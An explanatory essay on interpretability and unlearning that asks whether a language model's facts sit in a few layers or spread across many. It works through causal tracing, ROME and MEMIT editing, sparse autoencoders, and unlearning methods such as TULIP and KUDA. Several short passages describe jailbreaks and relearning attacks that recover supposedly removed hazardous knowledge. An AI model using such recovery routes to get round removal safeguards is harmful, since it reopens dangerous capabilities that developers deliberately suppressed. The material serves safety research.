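# Is a language model's knowledge held in single layers or spread across many, and can it be removed for good?

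## How layers share one running state, and what it means to remove knowledge

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. What it retains from training, such as the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain, is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers sometimes want to remove a piece of that knowledge, such as a private person's address, a copyrighted text, or instructions for a weapon. They could retrain the model from scratch without the offending documents, but few can afford to do that for every request, so researchers look for ways to change the finished model instead. How well this can work depends partly on how the weights store the knowledge. An engineer might be able to find and rewrite a fact stored in one place, but changing one place may do very little if the fact is stored in several.

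Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector, called its embedding, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of a later one, so information about "capital" and "Spain" can be combined at the last word of "The capital of Spain is". The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a step called unembedding turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to choose the next token.

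### The residual stream

Neither attention nor the MLP replaces the vector it works on. Each computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of transformers on this running vector, the residual stream. If x(0) is a token's embedding, and a(i) and m(i) are what the attention and the MLP of layer i add, then the state that layer L reads is

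x(L) = x(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + [a(2) + m(2)] + … + [a(L−1) + m(L−1)].

Layer 30 can therefore read what layer 5 wrote directly from the stream. Elhage and colleagues note that what a layer adds stays in the stream unless another layer actively deletes it. They saw hints of such deletion in certain MLP neurons, whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, so that they subtract what they detect. Deletion is plausible because space in the stream is scarce. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model together have 100 neurons for every dimension.

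The sum is exact, but later terms depend on earlier ones. Layer 6 computes its contribution from a state that already includes layer 5's, so removing layer 5's term generally changes all the later terms too. Each layer also rescales the state before using it (layer normalisation), so the size of a contribution matters only relative to the rest of the state.

### Keys, values and features

Most of the weights are in the MLP layers, and these are where researchers usually look for facts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading such a layer as a lookup table. Leaving out constant terms, its output is

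m(x) = f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + … ,

where each kᵢ is a key, each vᵢ is the value that belongs to it, and f is a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A key that matches the current state gets a large coefficient, and the layer adds the corresponding value to the stream. One could imagine a key that matches "capital of" together with "Spain", and a value that points towards "Madrid".

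The evidence came from a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly shallow, such as texts ending in the same word, while those in the upper layers were more often about meaning, such as texts about television shows. But a typical input activated between 10 and 50% of a layer's keys, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every value in it. So the lookup picture does not give each fact its own slot, even within one layer. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still supports using that picture to interpret these layers, by comparing the keys and values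 with a much newer tool.

That newer tool starts from features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually taken to be a direction in its activations (the vectors it computes as it runs). *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed in small networks that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, discusses the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Feature A pushes a single number h up and feature B pushes it down, so that h = A − B. If the two are rarely active together, ReLU(h) recovers A and ReLU(−h) recovers B almost perfectly, while a purely linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained. When both features are active, they partly cancel. Superposition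 makes it harder to remove knowledge cleanly, because erasing the direction for one fact disturbs every feature whose direction overlaps with it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a second, small network that researchers train on the activations h of one layer. Its encoder computes a long list of coefficients, z = f(Uh + b), and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them, ĥ = Dz + c. The columns of D are the candidate feature directions. Training minimises

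‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, the sparsity penalty, pushes most coefficients to zero, so that each activation comes out as a sum of a few directions. (Some later designs drop the penalty and simply keep the largest few coefficients.) These dictionaries can be very large. One for Claude 3 Sonnet, from 2024, has 34 million entries, of which roughly 12 million are ever active.

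Counting an SAE's dictionary entries as features would be a mistake, because a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the entries match what the network itself represents. In a test that Shi and colleagues describe, researchers generated artificial activations from 3,200 directions they had chosen. Two common kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the directions, while another kind recovered 99.9% of them.

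### Four ways for a fact to be "across layers"

An SAE describes one layer, but a fact can show up in more than one. The phrase "spread across layers" covers several quite different arrangements. The numbers and layers below are invented, but researchers have proposed these arrangements for real models.

Cross-layer superposition is the least obvious way for knowledge to be spread across layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* that two neighbouring layers are almost parallel branches, since both add to the same stream. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it can split one step between two neighbouring layers. Suppose a direction of length 1 stands for "the answer is Madrid". Layer 5 recognises the question and writes 0.6 of the direction, and layer 6 independently recognises it and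 writes 0.4. A probe at layer 7, which here measures how far the state extends along the direction, reads 1.0. If an engineer then edits layer 5 so that it writes nothing, the probe still reads 0.4 because of layer 6.

A persistent feature looks similar, but a single layer writes all of it. Layer 5 writes the full 1.0, and the stream carries it to later layers. Separate SAEs at layers 6 to 20 would each contain a Madrid feature, giving fifteen copies of something the model computed once.

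In a multi-step circuit, one layer produces an intermediate feature and a later layer uses it to produce another. For example, layer 5 might write "the country Spain", and layer 12 might combine that with "capital" to write "Madrid".

Duplicate storage means that the weights of more than one layer contain the fact, and different questions use different copies. A model asked for the capital of Spain can look up Madrid at layer 5. If it is asked for the capital of Cervantes's home country, it first has to work out that the country is Spain. If it gets there only at layer 15, it can't use the copy at layer 5 and needs a second one in a later layer. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* supports this with measurements of how much transformers of different sizes can learn. Answering two-hop questions like this one directly seems to require learning each fact twice,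 while answering them with written-out reasoning does not.

The same edit, one that stops layer 5 from contributing, has a different outcome in each case.

| Arrangement | What layer 5 contributed | What the edit leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer superposition | 0.6 of the Madrid direction | 0.4, from layer 6 |
| Persistent feature | The whole direction | Nothing, at any later layer |
| Multi-step circuit | "The country Spain" | No Madrid, but also no Spanish currency or language; layer 12 can still turn "Spain" into "Madrid" if another component supplies "Spain" |
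| Duplicate storage | The copy for the direct question | A wrong or missing answer to the direct question, and "Madrid" for the one about Cervantes |

Whether the model can still answer from the remaining 0.4 in the first row depends on how later layers respond to it. If a later layer responds only above 0.5, the answer disappears from the output even though two fifths of the signal remains, and raising layer 6's contribution by a little over 0.1 would restore the answer.

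Reading the stream does not always distinguish these cases. Suppose layer 6 only amplifies, adding two thirds of whatever value is already present along the Madrid direction, regardless of the question. If that value is 0.6, layer 6 adds 0.4, and the probe at layer 7 reads 1.0 as before. But the edit to layer 5 now leaves nothing, because layer 6 has nothing to amplify. Lindsey and colleagues raised this alternative about their own results. A feature that grows gradually over several layers is consistent with cross-layer superposition, but one layer might also produce it and the next strengthen it.

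Features persist across layers less simply than the additive stream suggests. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained a single SAE on the states from every layer of a model. For any one token, an entry in the SAE was often active at only one layer, though they had expected entries to switch on at some layer and stay on. The active layer also differed from token to token, even though the states of adjacent layers were similar overall. Part of the explanation may be that the SAE assumes a feature keeps its direction, so a feature whose direction changes across layers would look like several short-lived ones. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this by first translating each layer's states into a common format, but the results were much the same.

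### Reading a state and intervening on it

The logit lens is the easiest way to inspect a model's running state. It applies the unembedding step, which normally comes after the last layer, to the state at an earlier layer to show which tokens that state is closest to. Lincroft and colleagues apply it to a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, where the tokens closest to the layer-20 state at "Tower" include "France" in first place and "Paris" in third. This ranking is evidence of what the state contains, but not of what the model goes on to use.

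Researchers intervene in a model's computation to see how its parts affect the output. In ablation, they overwrite one component's activity with zeros or with its average over many texts, and measure how the output changes. In activation patching, which is more selective, they save an activation from a run on one prompt and insert it at the same place in a run on another. When Lincroft and colleagues move the layer-20 state at "Tower" into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". The top reading of that state was "France", but it carried enough information for the model to answer "Paris".

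Patching an activation at one layer can restore a fact without showing which layer's weights supplied it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron one layer up detects the combination. Restoring the neuron's output during a run on random words makes the model predict "Prize", although the head is just as necessary to the circuit. This works because the restored output comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". Similarly, a patch at layer 12 can carry over a fact that the weights of layer 5 supplied.

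Disabling components one at a time has the opposite weakness. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, disabling one leaves the answer unchanged, so each looks unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate and recommend restoring components in a broken run when such redundancy is likely. If both components are necessary, as in an AND gate, disabling them one at a time finds both.

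### Suppression and deletion

All of these interventions last for one run, whereas knowledge editing and unlearning change the weights. An edit changes the model's answer about one fact, for example making it name Seville as the capital of Spain. Unlearning is meant to remove a body of knowledge or a capability. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes the usual goal as a model that nobody could distinguish from one trained without the data in question.

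A model that no longer gives an answer may still hold the knowledge in its weights. This is called suppression, whereas deletion removes the knowledge from the weights. Papers on unlearning do not always keep the two separate. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) defines the task as to "erase or suppress" undesirable knowledge, but then describes an ideal that only erasure would meet. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds an intermediate level, where the internal representation of the knowledge is weaker but partial recovery may still be possible.

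The most exact definition of deletion comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Take the question whether the founding year of the World Health Organization is 1948 or 1949. Call the true answer Y, the trained weights θ and the unlearning procedure U. The procedure has removed the answer if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

that is, if the mutual information between the final weights and the answer is zero. Had the true year been 1949, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. The definition suits only facts that no one could guess from the rest of what the model retains, and Madrid is a poor candidate. A model that still has the address of the Spanish parliament can work out the capital.

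Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so researchers use tests, each of which measures something narrower.

A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that tries to detect knowledge in a model's activations. It can miss knowledge stored in the weights, because weights that the input does not trigger don't affect the activations. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, a method that scrambles activations on dangerous topics, but jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a safeguard) still extract the knowledge from those models. Probes can also appear to find knowledge that a model hasn't learned. In a study of chess-playing networks that Shi and colleagues review, probes scored 0.89 at detecting castling rights in a network with random weights, because castling rights correlate with the move number.

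Patching offers a stricter check on the hidden states. Lee and colleagues compare three models: the original, the unlearned one, and one that never saw the data. They insert the unlearned model's state at a given layer into the original and measure how far the log probability of the correct answer falls. They then divide this drop by the drop from inserting the state of the model that never saw the data. A ratio of 1 means that the two states are equally uninformative about the fact, and 0 means that the fact is intact. On one question, a model trained to respond with "I don't know" had an overall erasure score of 0.801 by the logit lens but 0.209 by patching. The researchers attribute the gap to unlearning having shifted the information into a form that the fixed unembedding step could not decode but the original's later layers could. Across 60 models whose exposure to the data was known,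 patching also better distinguished those that had seen the data from those that had not, scoring 0.971 against 0.927 for the logit lens, where 1 is perfect.

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) inserted SAE features from an original image classifier into unlearned versions, multiplying the difference between the original and unlearned models by ten. For most of the 12 unlearning methods they tested, the model then recognised the "forgotten" class again, and they concluded that these methods suppress knowledge rather than delete it. But they supplied the features at great strength, so the recovery mainly shows that later layers can still use them. It is weaker evidence about whether earlier layers still produce them.

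In a relearning test, researchers briefly train the unlearned model and check whether the knowledge returns faster than a model could learn it from scratch. This requires a baseline for how long learning from scratch takes. Lee and colleagues use their never-trained model as the baseline. There is usually no such model for knowledge from a model's main training, so Deeb and Roger split the facts instead. They unlearn 785 facts that are unrelated to one another, retrain the model on 628 of them, and test it on the other 157. Learning when one event happened does not teach a model when an unrelated one did, so any of the 157 facts that return must have still been in the weights.

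A multi-hop question, which requires chaining two or more facts, tests whether the model can still use the removed fact as a step towards another answer. The question about Cervantes would expose a second copy of the Madrid fact that the model never uses when answering the direct question. The model can also answer correctly by inferring the missing fact from what it has kept. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) uses the term "deep unlearning" for removal that also prevents this inference. A wrong answer is harder to interpret because models often fail at multi-hop questions even when nothing has been removed, so the result is meaningful only when compared with the same model's answers from before the change.

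Researchers draw three conclusions from the shared stream. The first is that a few layers hold a given fact, and that an engineer can find those layers and edit the fact there. The second is that features extend over many layers, so describing them requires tools that also span layers. One such tool is the crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that reads from and writes to several layers at once. Another is the cross-layer transcoder, which *Circuit Tracing* substitutes for a model's MLP layers. The third is that lasting removal depends on how training changes the weights, not on finding the right place.

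## The view that knowledge can be found and edited in a few layers

The idea that engineers can find and edit a fact in a few layers took hold in 2022 with *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), a study of the 48-layer model GPT-2 XL. The researchers looked for the internal states that matter most when the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They then tested their answer by rewriting a single matrix to see whether the model would place the Space Needle in another city.

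### Causal tracing

Their search method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses a deliberately damaged prompt. It takes three runs.

In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save every state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), and the probability of "Seattle" falls. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore the clean state at one token and one layer, then let the model continue. That state's indirect effect is how much restoring it raises the probability of "Seattle". The total effect is the drop in that probability from the clean run to the corrupted run.

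Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. States at the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected, because the model must have the answer by then. The cluster of important states at the subject was a new finding. The model seemed to do much of its recall of "Seattle" at "Needle", several words before it had to answer.

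A patch alone doesn't show which weights supplied a fact, so Meng and colleagues added a control in which they restored a clean state at the subject but froze that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Clean states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. So a clean early state helps mainly because the middle MLPs then process it. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such pattern. When the researchers restored MLP and attention outputs separately, the MLPs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

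These numbers support a weaker claim than that each fact is stored in a single layer. The best single state recovered less than half of the total effect. From them, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that MLPs throughout the middle layers each add information about the subject, and that attention then copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of those middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

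### Rewriting one matrix

The second half of the study presents an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the whole vector of neuron activations inside the MLP, whereas in the lookup picture of Geva and colleagues each neuron has its own key. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key k\* that represents the Space Needle and a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes W so that k\* produces v\*, while disturbing everything else as little as possible.

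Suppose the columns of K are the keys that the layer already handles and the columns of V are their values. Write C for KKᵀ. If training has fitted W to these pairs by least squares, then

WC = VKᵀ.

The new matrix Ŵ should minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*. Introducing a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ for the constraint gives

ŴC − VKᵀ = Λk\*ᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and since C is symmetric,

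Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

Substituting Ŵ into the constraint gives Λ. The correction has "rank one", meaning it is a column times a row, so it can change the layer's output only along the direction from the old value to the new one. For any other key k, the output moves by the fraction (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*) of that distance. If this fraction is 0.05 for the Eiffel Tower, the edit moves the Eiffel Tower's output 5% as far as it moves the Space Needle's.

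Nobody has a list of the keys that a trained layer handles, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. To get k\*, they averaged the activations at "Needle" over texts in which random words came before the name. To get v\*, they used gradient descent to adjust the MLP's output at "Needle" until the model answered "Paris". Because the key stands for the subject alone, the new value affects every question about the Space Needle. The search therefore also penalised changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a".

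On 10,000 question-answering facts, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time. That figure says little about location, because ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%. But the fine-tuned model gave the new answer to only 47.2% of paraphrased questions, and paraphrases are where a well-placed edit should do better. In a more recent test on the 28-layer GPT-J, He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, made ROME edits at four depths:

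| Edited layer | Prefers new answer | Same, when paraphrased | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 99.5% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.5% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 97% | 92.5% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 94% | 73.0% | 65.6% |

Early layers are clearly better places to edit, though even there the edited fact often fails as a step in a longer chain of reasoning. But an edit at layer 20 still works 94% of the time (last row), which I think matters more for removal.

 

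An engineer can write a fact into a layer well past the ones that tracing identifies. An edit can change the model's answer from "Seattle" to "Paris" by writing "Paris" strongly enough, without touching the weights that supplied "Seattle", so a successful edit is poor evidence about where the original fact was stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found surprising differences between the layers that tracing identifies and those where editing works.

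### From one layer to six

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers. They repeated the tracing on GPT-J and found that the MLPs in layers 3 to 8 took part in recall. These MLPs all add to the same residual stream, so each can supply part of a new fact.

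MEMIT first finds the state that layer 8 would need to have at the subject for the model to give the new answer. It then works upwards. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the gap between the current state and the desired one, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. The method recomputes the states after each step, because a change to layer 3 alters what layer 4 reads. Within a layer, the update for a whole batch of facts is

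Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where K₁ holds the new keys, R the difference between the desired and current outputs, and C₀ is the estimate of the old keys' KKᵀ, scaled by a constant that sets how strongly to protect old facts.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as differing in their constraints. ROME requires the new value to be stored exactly, while MEMIT balances it against preserving the old ones. With a single new fact, MEMIT's formula moves the output by s/(1 + s) of the desired distance, where s = k\*ᵀC₀⁻¹k\*, so an edit to one layer always falls a little short.

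Spreading the edits across layers works better at scale. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, against 27.0% before. After 10,000 sequential edits with ROME, the figures were 21.0% and 0.9%. Some interference remains even when edits are spread. When *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to one fact after another, accuracy on neighbouring facts fell steadily, although the model lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits with ROME.

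MEMIT stores a new fact across six layers, each writing part of one direction, which the previous section called cross-layer superposition. This doesn't show that training stored the model's original facts the same way.

### How a fact reaches the answer

Tracing identified two important positions, the subject's last token and the end of the prompt, but did not show what happens between them. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) proposed three steps. First, early and middle layers enrich the subject, so that the state at "Needle" holds many attributes of the Space Needle. Second, the relation, "is in downtown", passes to the prompt's last position. Third, attention in later layers extracts the attribute that fits the relation.

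In the last step, attention picks out "Seattle" from the many other things in the subject's enriched state, rather than simply copying the state. When the attention output ranked the right attribute first among all tokens, that attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state. Extraction also depends on enrichment, since replacing the subject's state with one from an early layer cut the rate of successful extraction by up to 50%.

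On this account, an engineer could intervene in more than one place. Blocking enrichment would remove the fact before attention could retrieve it, whereas blocking extraction would leave "Seattle" in the subject's state, where another component could still use it.

### A model that never learned the fact

Causal tracing has a weakness that matters for removal. The model that receives the clean state already has the fact in its weights, so its later layers may be helping to complete the answer. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a receiving model that had never learned the fact.

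They worked with TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all the authors and another, the oracle, on all but 5% of them. Then they ran the oracle on questions about the missing authors and, at one layer, replaced its state at the final position with the state from the fully trained model. The oracle, which lacked the fact, still computed all later layers and every state at earlier tokens.

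On its own, the oracle predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, helped by the test supplying the preceding words of the answer, which makes many tokens easy to guess. With the transplanted state, it predicted all of them. A transplant at the last layer is almost guaranteed to succeed, since little remains but the unembedding, so the informative result is how early transplants start to work. Kim and colleagues define the formation–readout boundary as the earliest layer from which a transplant succeeds at that layer and every later one. The model is still forming the answer until this boundary, and the remaining layers only read it out, which a model that never learned the fact can do equally well. The boundary varied widely between inputs.

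Their removal method, TULIP, uses this boundary. There is normally no oracle, so TULIP uses the logit lens to estimate the boundary as the earliest layer from which the answer stays ranked first. It then trains the model to make the state at that layer perpendicular to the answer's unembedding vector. A second loss term keeps the states for other data close to their original values.

The main score on TOFU is a p-value from a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the oracle, so a high score means the test found little evidence of a difference between them. On Llama-3.1-8B, TULIP scored 0.97, 0.89 and 0.72 when removing 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors, while the best competing method scored 0.84, 0.54 and 0.16. TULIP's answers also resembled the oracle's. When asked to name a geology author born in Karachi, who was called Hina Ameen in the training data, both models answered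 "Anaya Jehangir". But TULIP did worse than a competitor on a 3-billion-parameter model with 10% of the authors removed, scoring 0.16 against 0.37.

Two comparisons test the effect of the choice of layer alone. TULIP's loss worked less well when applied at one fixed layer for all inputs, no matter which layer, and when shifted to either side of each input's estimated boundary. The researchers also moved the losses of four other methods to the boundary, and all four methods improved. The score for RMU, the activation-scrambling method, rose from 0.088 to 0.394.

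The removal results are weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone for good. TULIP's score stayed high when the questions were reworded (0.81) and when the weights were rounded to 8 bits (0.92), but fell to 0.30 at 4 bits. Neither attack retrains the model, so the results don't show whether retraining would restore the knowledge. The loss also targets the component that the logit lens reads, and Lee and colleagues found that information can survive in forms that this lens misses. Transplanting the unlearned model's states back into the original would be a useful check.

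### Choosing layers for removal

In TULIP, the boundary determines where to apply the loss, but training can change all the weights below it. *QR-Erase* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) can instead restrict which layers' weights are edited. Lizzo and Heck fine-tune a model on the task they want to remove and record how much each layer's weights change. A layer's share of the total change is its "task energy". They then take out any part of the change shared with tasks they want to keep and subtract the rest from the original weights, either in every layer or only in those with above-average energy.

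The energy was concentrated in a few layers, and restricting the subtraction to them greatly improved forgetting on two tasks. Llama-3-70B's arithmetic accuracy fell from 99.5% to 81.3% with subtraction in all layers, and to 20.3% with subtraction in only the high-energy ones. Its accuracy on a related mathematics benchmark was almost the same either way (47.5% and 48.1%). A speech model's accuracy at identifying speakers from the recordings to be forgotten fell from 94.4% to 52.5% with all layers and to 15.7% with the selected ones. For facts about the authors in TOFU, the gain was small, from 0.243 to 0.279 on the p-value score.

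The arithmetic result is odd because both versions make the same changes in the selected layers, and the weaker one also subtracts from other layers. Those extra subtractions must have undone much of the forgetting, and the ability being concentrated in a few layers doesn't explain that on its own. Task energy also measures where fine-tuning changes the weights, which may not be where the ability already was. This is a concern for arithmetic because a model that scores 99.5% has little left to learn from arithmetic examples.

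*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) chooses layers by causal tracing. The method ranks MLPs by their causal effect on the model's recall of 1,000 facts, takes the top ten, and looks for four neighbouring layers, starting from the middle of that group and moving deeper. This search selected layers 6 to 9. The method then trains the second matrix of each MLP in those layers to move hidden states on the unwanted topic away from their original direction, and filters out changes that would affect other text.

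They tested this on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity where guessing scores 25%. The 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model fell from 63.8% to 29.9% on biology and from 43.8% to 26.8% on cybersecurity, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Training part of the attention as well worked much worse, since biology accuracy fell only to 41.4% and MMLU fell to 33.1%. On two newer models, the same addition improved forgetting slightly but again damaged general knowledge. These results support the emphasis on MLPs.

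The choice of layers mattered a great deal. Training layers 12 to 15 or 21 to 24 failed to remove the knowledge. Training layers 3 to 6 also failed and damaged the model, even though these layers had the highest causal effects. Any choice within layers 4 to 9 worked fairly well, so tracing found roughly the right region but not the best layers to train.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, used a different method and arrived at an even earlier layer. They took SAE features that were active on cybersecurity text in Gemma-2-2B and added multiples of their directions to the residual stream at six of the model's 26 layers. This steering lowered WMDP accuracy most at layer 3, the earliest they tried, and had less effect the deeper the layer. They then trained weights in layers 1 to 3, using SAE features to choose the directions,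 and WMDP accuracy fell from 37.6% to 23.9% with little loss on MMLU.

Their layer test, however, judged layers only by the drop in cybersecurity accuracy, which steering can also cause by damaging the model generally. In a separate comparison, strong steering of a single feature cut the MMLU score from 56.8% to 35.8% and the mathematics score to zero. A disturbance at layer 3 also passes through more later layers than one at layer 23, so it might do more damage wherever the knowledge is.

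### Why the papers disagree about layers

| Source | What the researchers measured | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues (ROME) | Single state that best restores the answer | 15 of 48 |
| Meng and colleagues (MEMIT) | MLPs that take part in recall | 3–8 of 28 |
| Fang and colleagues | MLPs with the highest causal effect | 3–6 |
| Fang and colleagues | Training that removes knowledge with little damage | 4–9 |
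| Wang and colleagues | Steering that lowers accuracy most | 3 of 26 |
| Kim and colleagues | Best single layer for the removal loss | Near the second-last of 32 |

Differences between models probably account for little of this. The tracing results all fall in roughly the first third of the network, and *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) applied MEMIT to a similar range in LLaMA, layers 5 to 10. The task doesn't seem to explain much either. Fang and colleagues found similar tracing profiles for general facts, Harry Potter and BBC news, and Wang and colleagues chose different layers from theirs for the same benchmark. Task energy varied between tasks, but it measures something else.

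The tracing and TULIP results seem to differ mainly because they use different measures. In Fang and colleagues' own experiments, the layers with the highest causal effect were not the best ones to train. Token position also matters, because the early cluster in tracing appears at the subject, while TULIP's boundary marks when the answer is ready at the final position, after attention has extracted it. The boundary should therefore come later than the cluster even if both describe the same recall.

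The late layer in the last row is where the loss is applied, so training can still change every layer below it, including the early ones. Fang and colleagues changed only the layers they selected, and changing late layers did not work. The two results are compatible if the early layers supply the knowledge and the late ones only carry it.

The choice of layer may also have affected the comparison between methods. Kim and colleagues report that RMU left biology accuracy at 45.2%, against 37.0% for TULIP. In Fang and colleagues' tests on the same model and benchmark, RMU lowered accuracy to 33.2% with a similar MMLU score. Both studies used harmless text from neighbouring subjects as the material to retain. Kim and colleagues searched for RMU's layer only between 20 and 25, and RMU trains only the chosen layer and the two before it. Other settings also differed between the studies, but Fang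 and colleagues' own method failed at those depths.

### What the view needs to be true

For removal to work this way, a fact must have a bottleneck, a small set of weights or states that recall has to pass through. There is good evidence for a bottleneck when the model is answering a single question. TULIP's transplants show that one vector at one position can carry the whole answer, and the tracing control shows that the middle MLPs play a large part in producing it. But many layers may have contributed to that vector, so a bottleneck in the state doesn't establish that there is one in the weights.

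To remove a fact, closing the bottleneck must also close every other route to it. Restoration experiments cannot show that it does, because two separate routes could each be enough to bring the answer back. TULIP's varying boundary makes this requirement harder to meet, because the location depends on the input rather than on the fact. If a differently worded question uses other weights, an engineer who has closed the first route still has to find the second.

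## The view that features are spread across layers, and the crosscoder

TULIP's transplants showed that one state can carry a whole answer, but not how many layers helped to write it. In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues gave a reason to expect that several layers often do. Take two neighbouring MLPs, m₅ and m₆, and leave out attention and normalisation. If the state before them is x, the state after them is

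x + m₅(x) + m₆(x + m₅(x)).

If the two MLPs worked side by side, the result would be x + m₅(x) + m₆(x). When they run in sequence, the only difference is that layer 6's input also includes layer 5's output, m₅(x). If layer 6's neurons don't respond to that addition, the result is the same, and the two layers act as a single MLP with twice as many neurons.

A model with more layers than it needs could then carry out one step of a computation with some neurons in layer 5 and the rest in layer 6. Training adjusts all the layers at once to improve the final prediction, and that objective does not reward keeping the neurons for one step in the same layer.

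### One computation scattered over every layer

A hand-built example shows how far this splitting can go. A network receives 1,000 features, each on or off, with only a few on at a time, and must compute whether both features in each pair are on (a logical AND). There are 499,500 pairs, so a network with 1,000 neurons can't give each pair its own neuron. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a single MLP layer that computes the AND of every pair by sharing neurons between pairs.

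In a simplified version, each neuron takes input from a random tenth of the features and outputs one less than the number of them that are on, or zero if none are. For any given pair of features, about ten neurons take input from both. When both features are on, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. When only one is on, along with one feature from outside the pair, a neuron outputs 1 only if it also takes input from the outside feature, and about one in ten does. The average over the ten neurons is therefore at least 1 in the first case and about 0.1 in the second, which is enough to tell the two cases apart.

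These neurons don't have to be in the same layer. We can divide the residual stream into two parts with no directions in common, one for the inputs and one for the results, and put each neuron in one of 20 layers at random. Every neuron reads only from the first part and writes only to the second, so no layer's output can disturb another layer's input, and the network computes exactly what the single layer did. But the ten neurons for one pair are now in about eight different layers. Halfway through the layers, only about half of them have written their output, so a pair whose value should be 1 has a value of about 0.5. An SAE trained on that layer would be fitting incomplete results.

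Suppose an engineer wants this network to stop detecting one pair. Zeroing the output of one layer would lower the average for about 40% of all pairs, typically by a tenth, but would eliminate almost none. Changing all ten neurons would work, but each also helps detect nearly 5,000 other pairs. The engineer could instead subtract that pair's result from the stream after the last layer. This takes only one edit, but it suppresses the result rather than removing it, because the neurons that compute it don't change.

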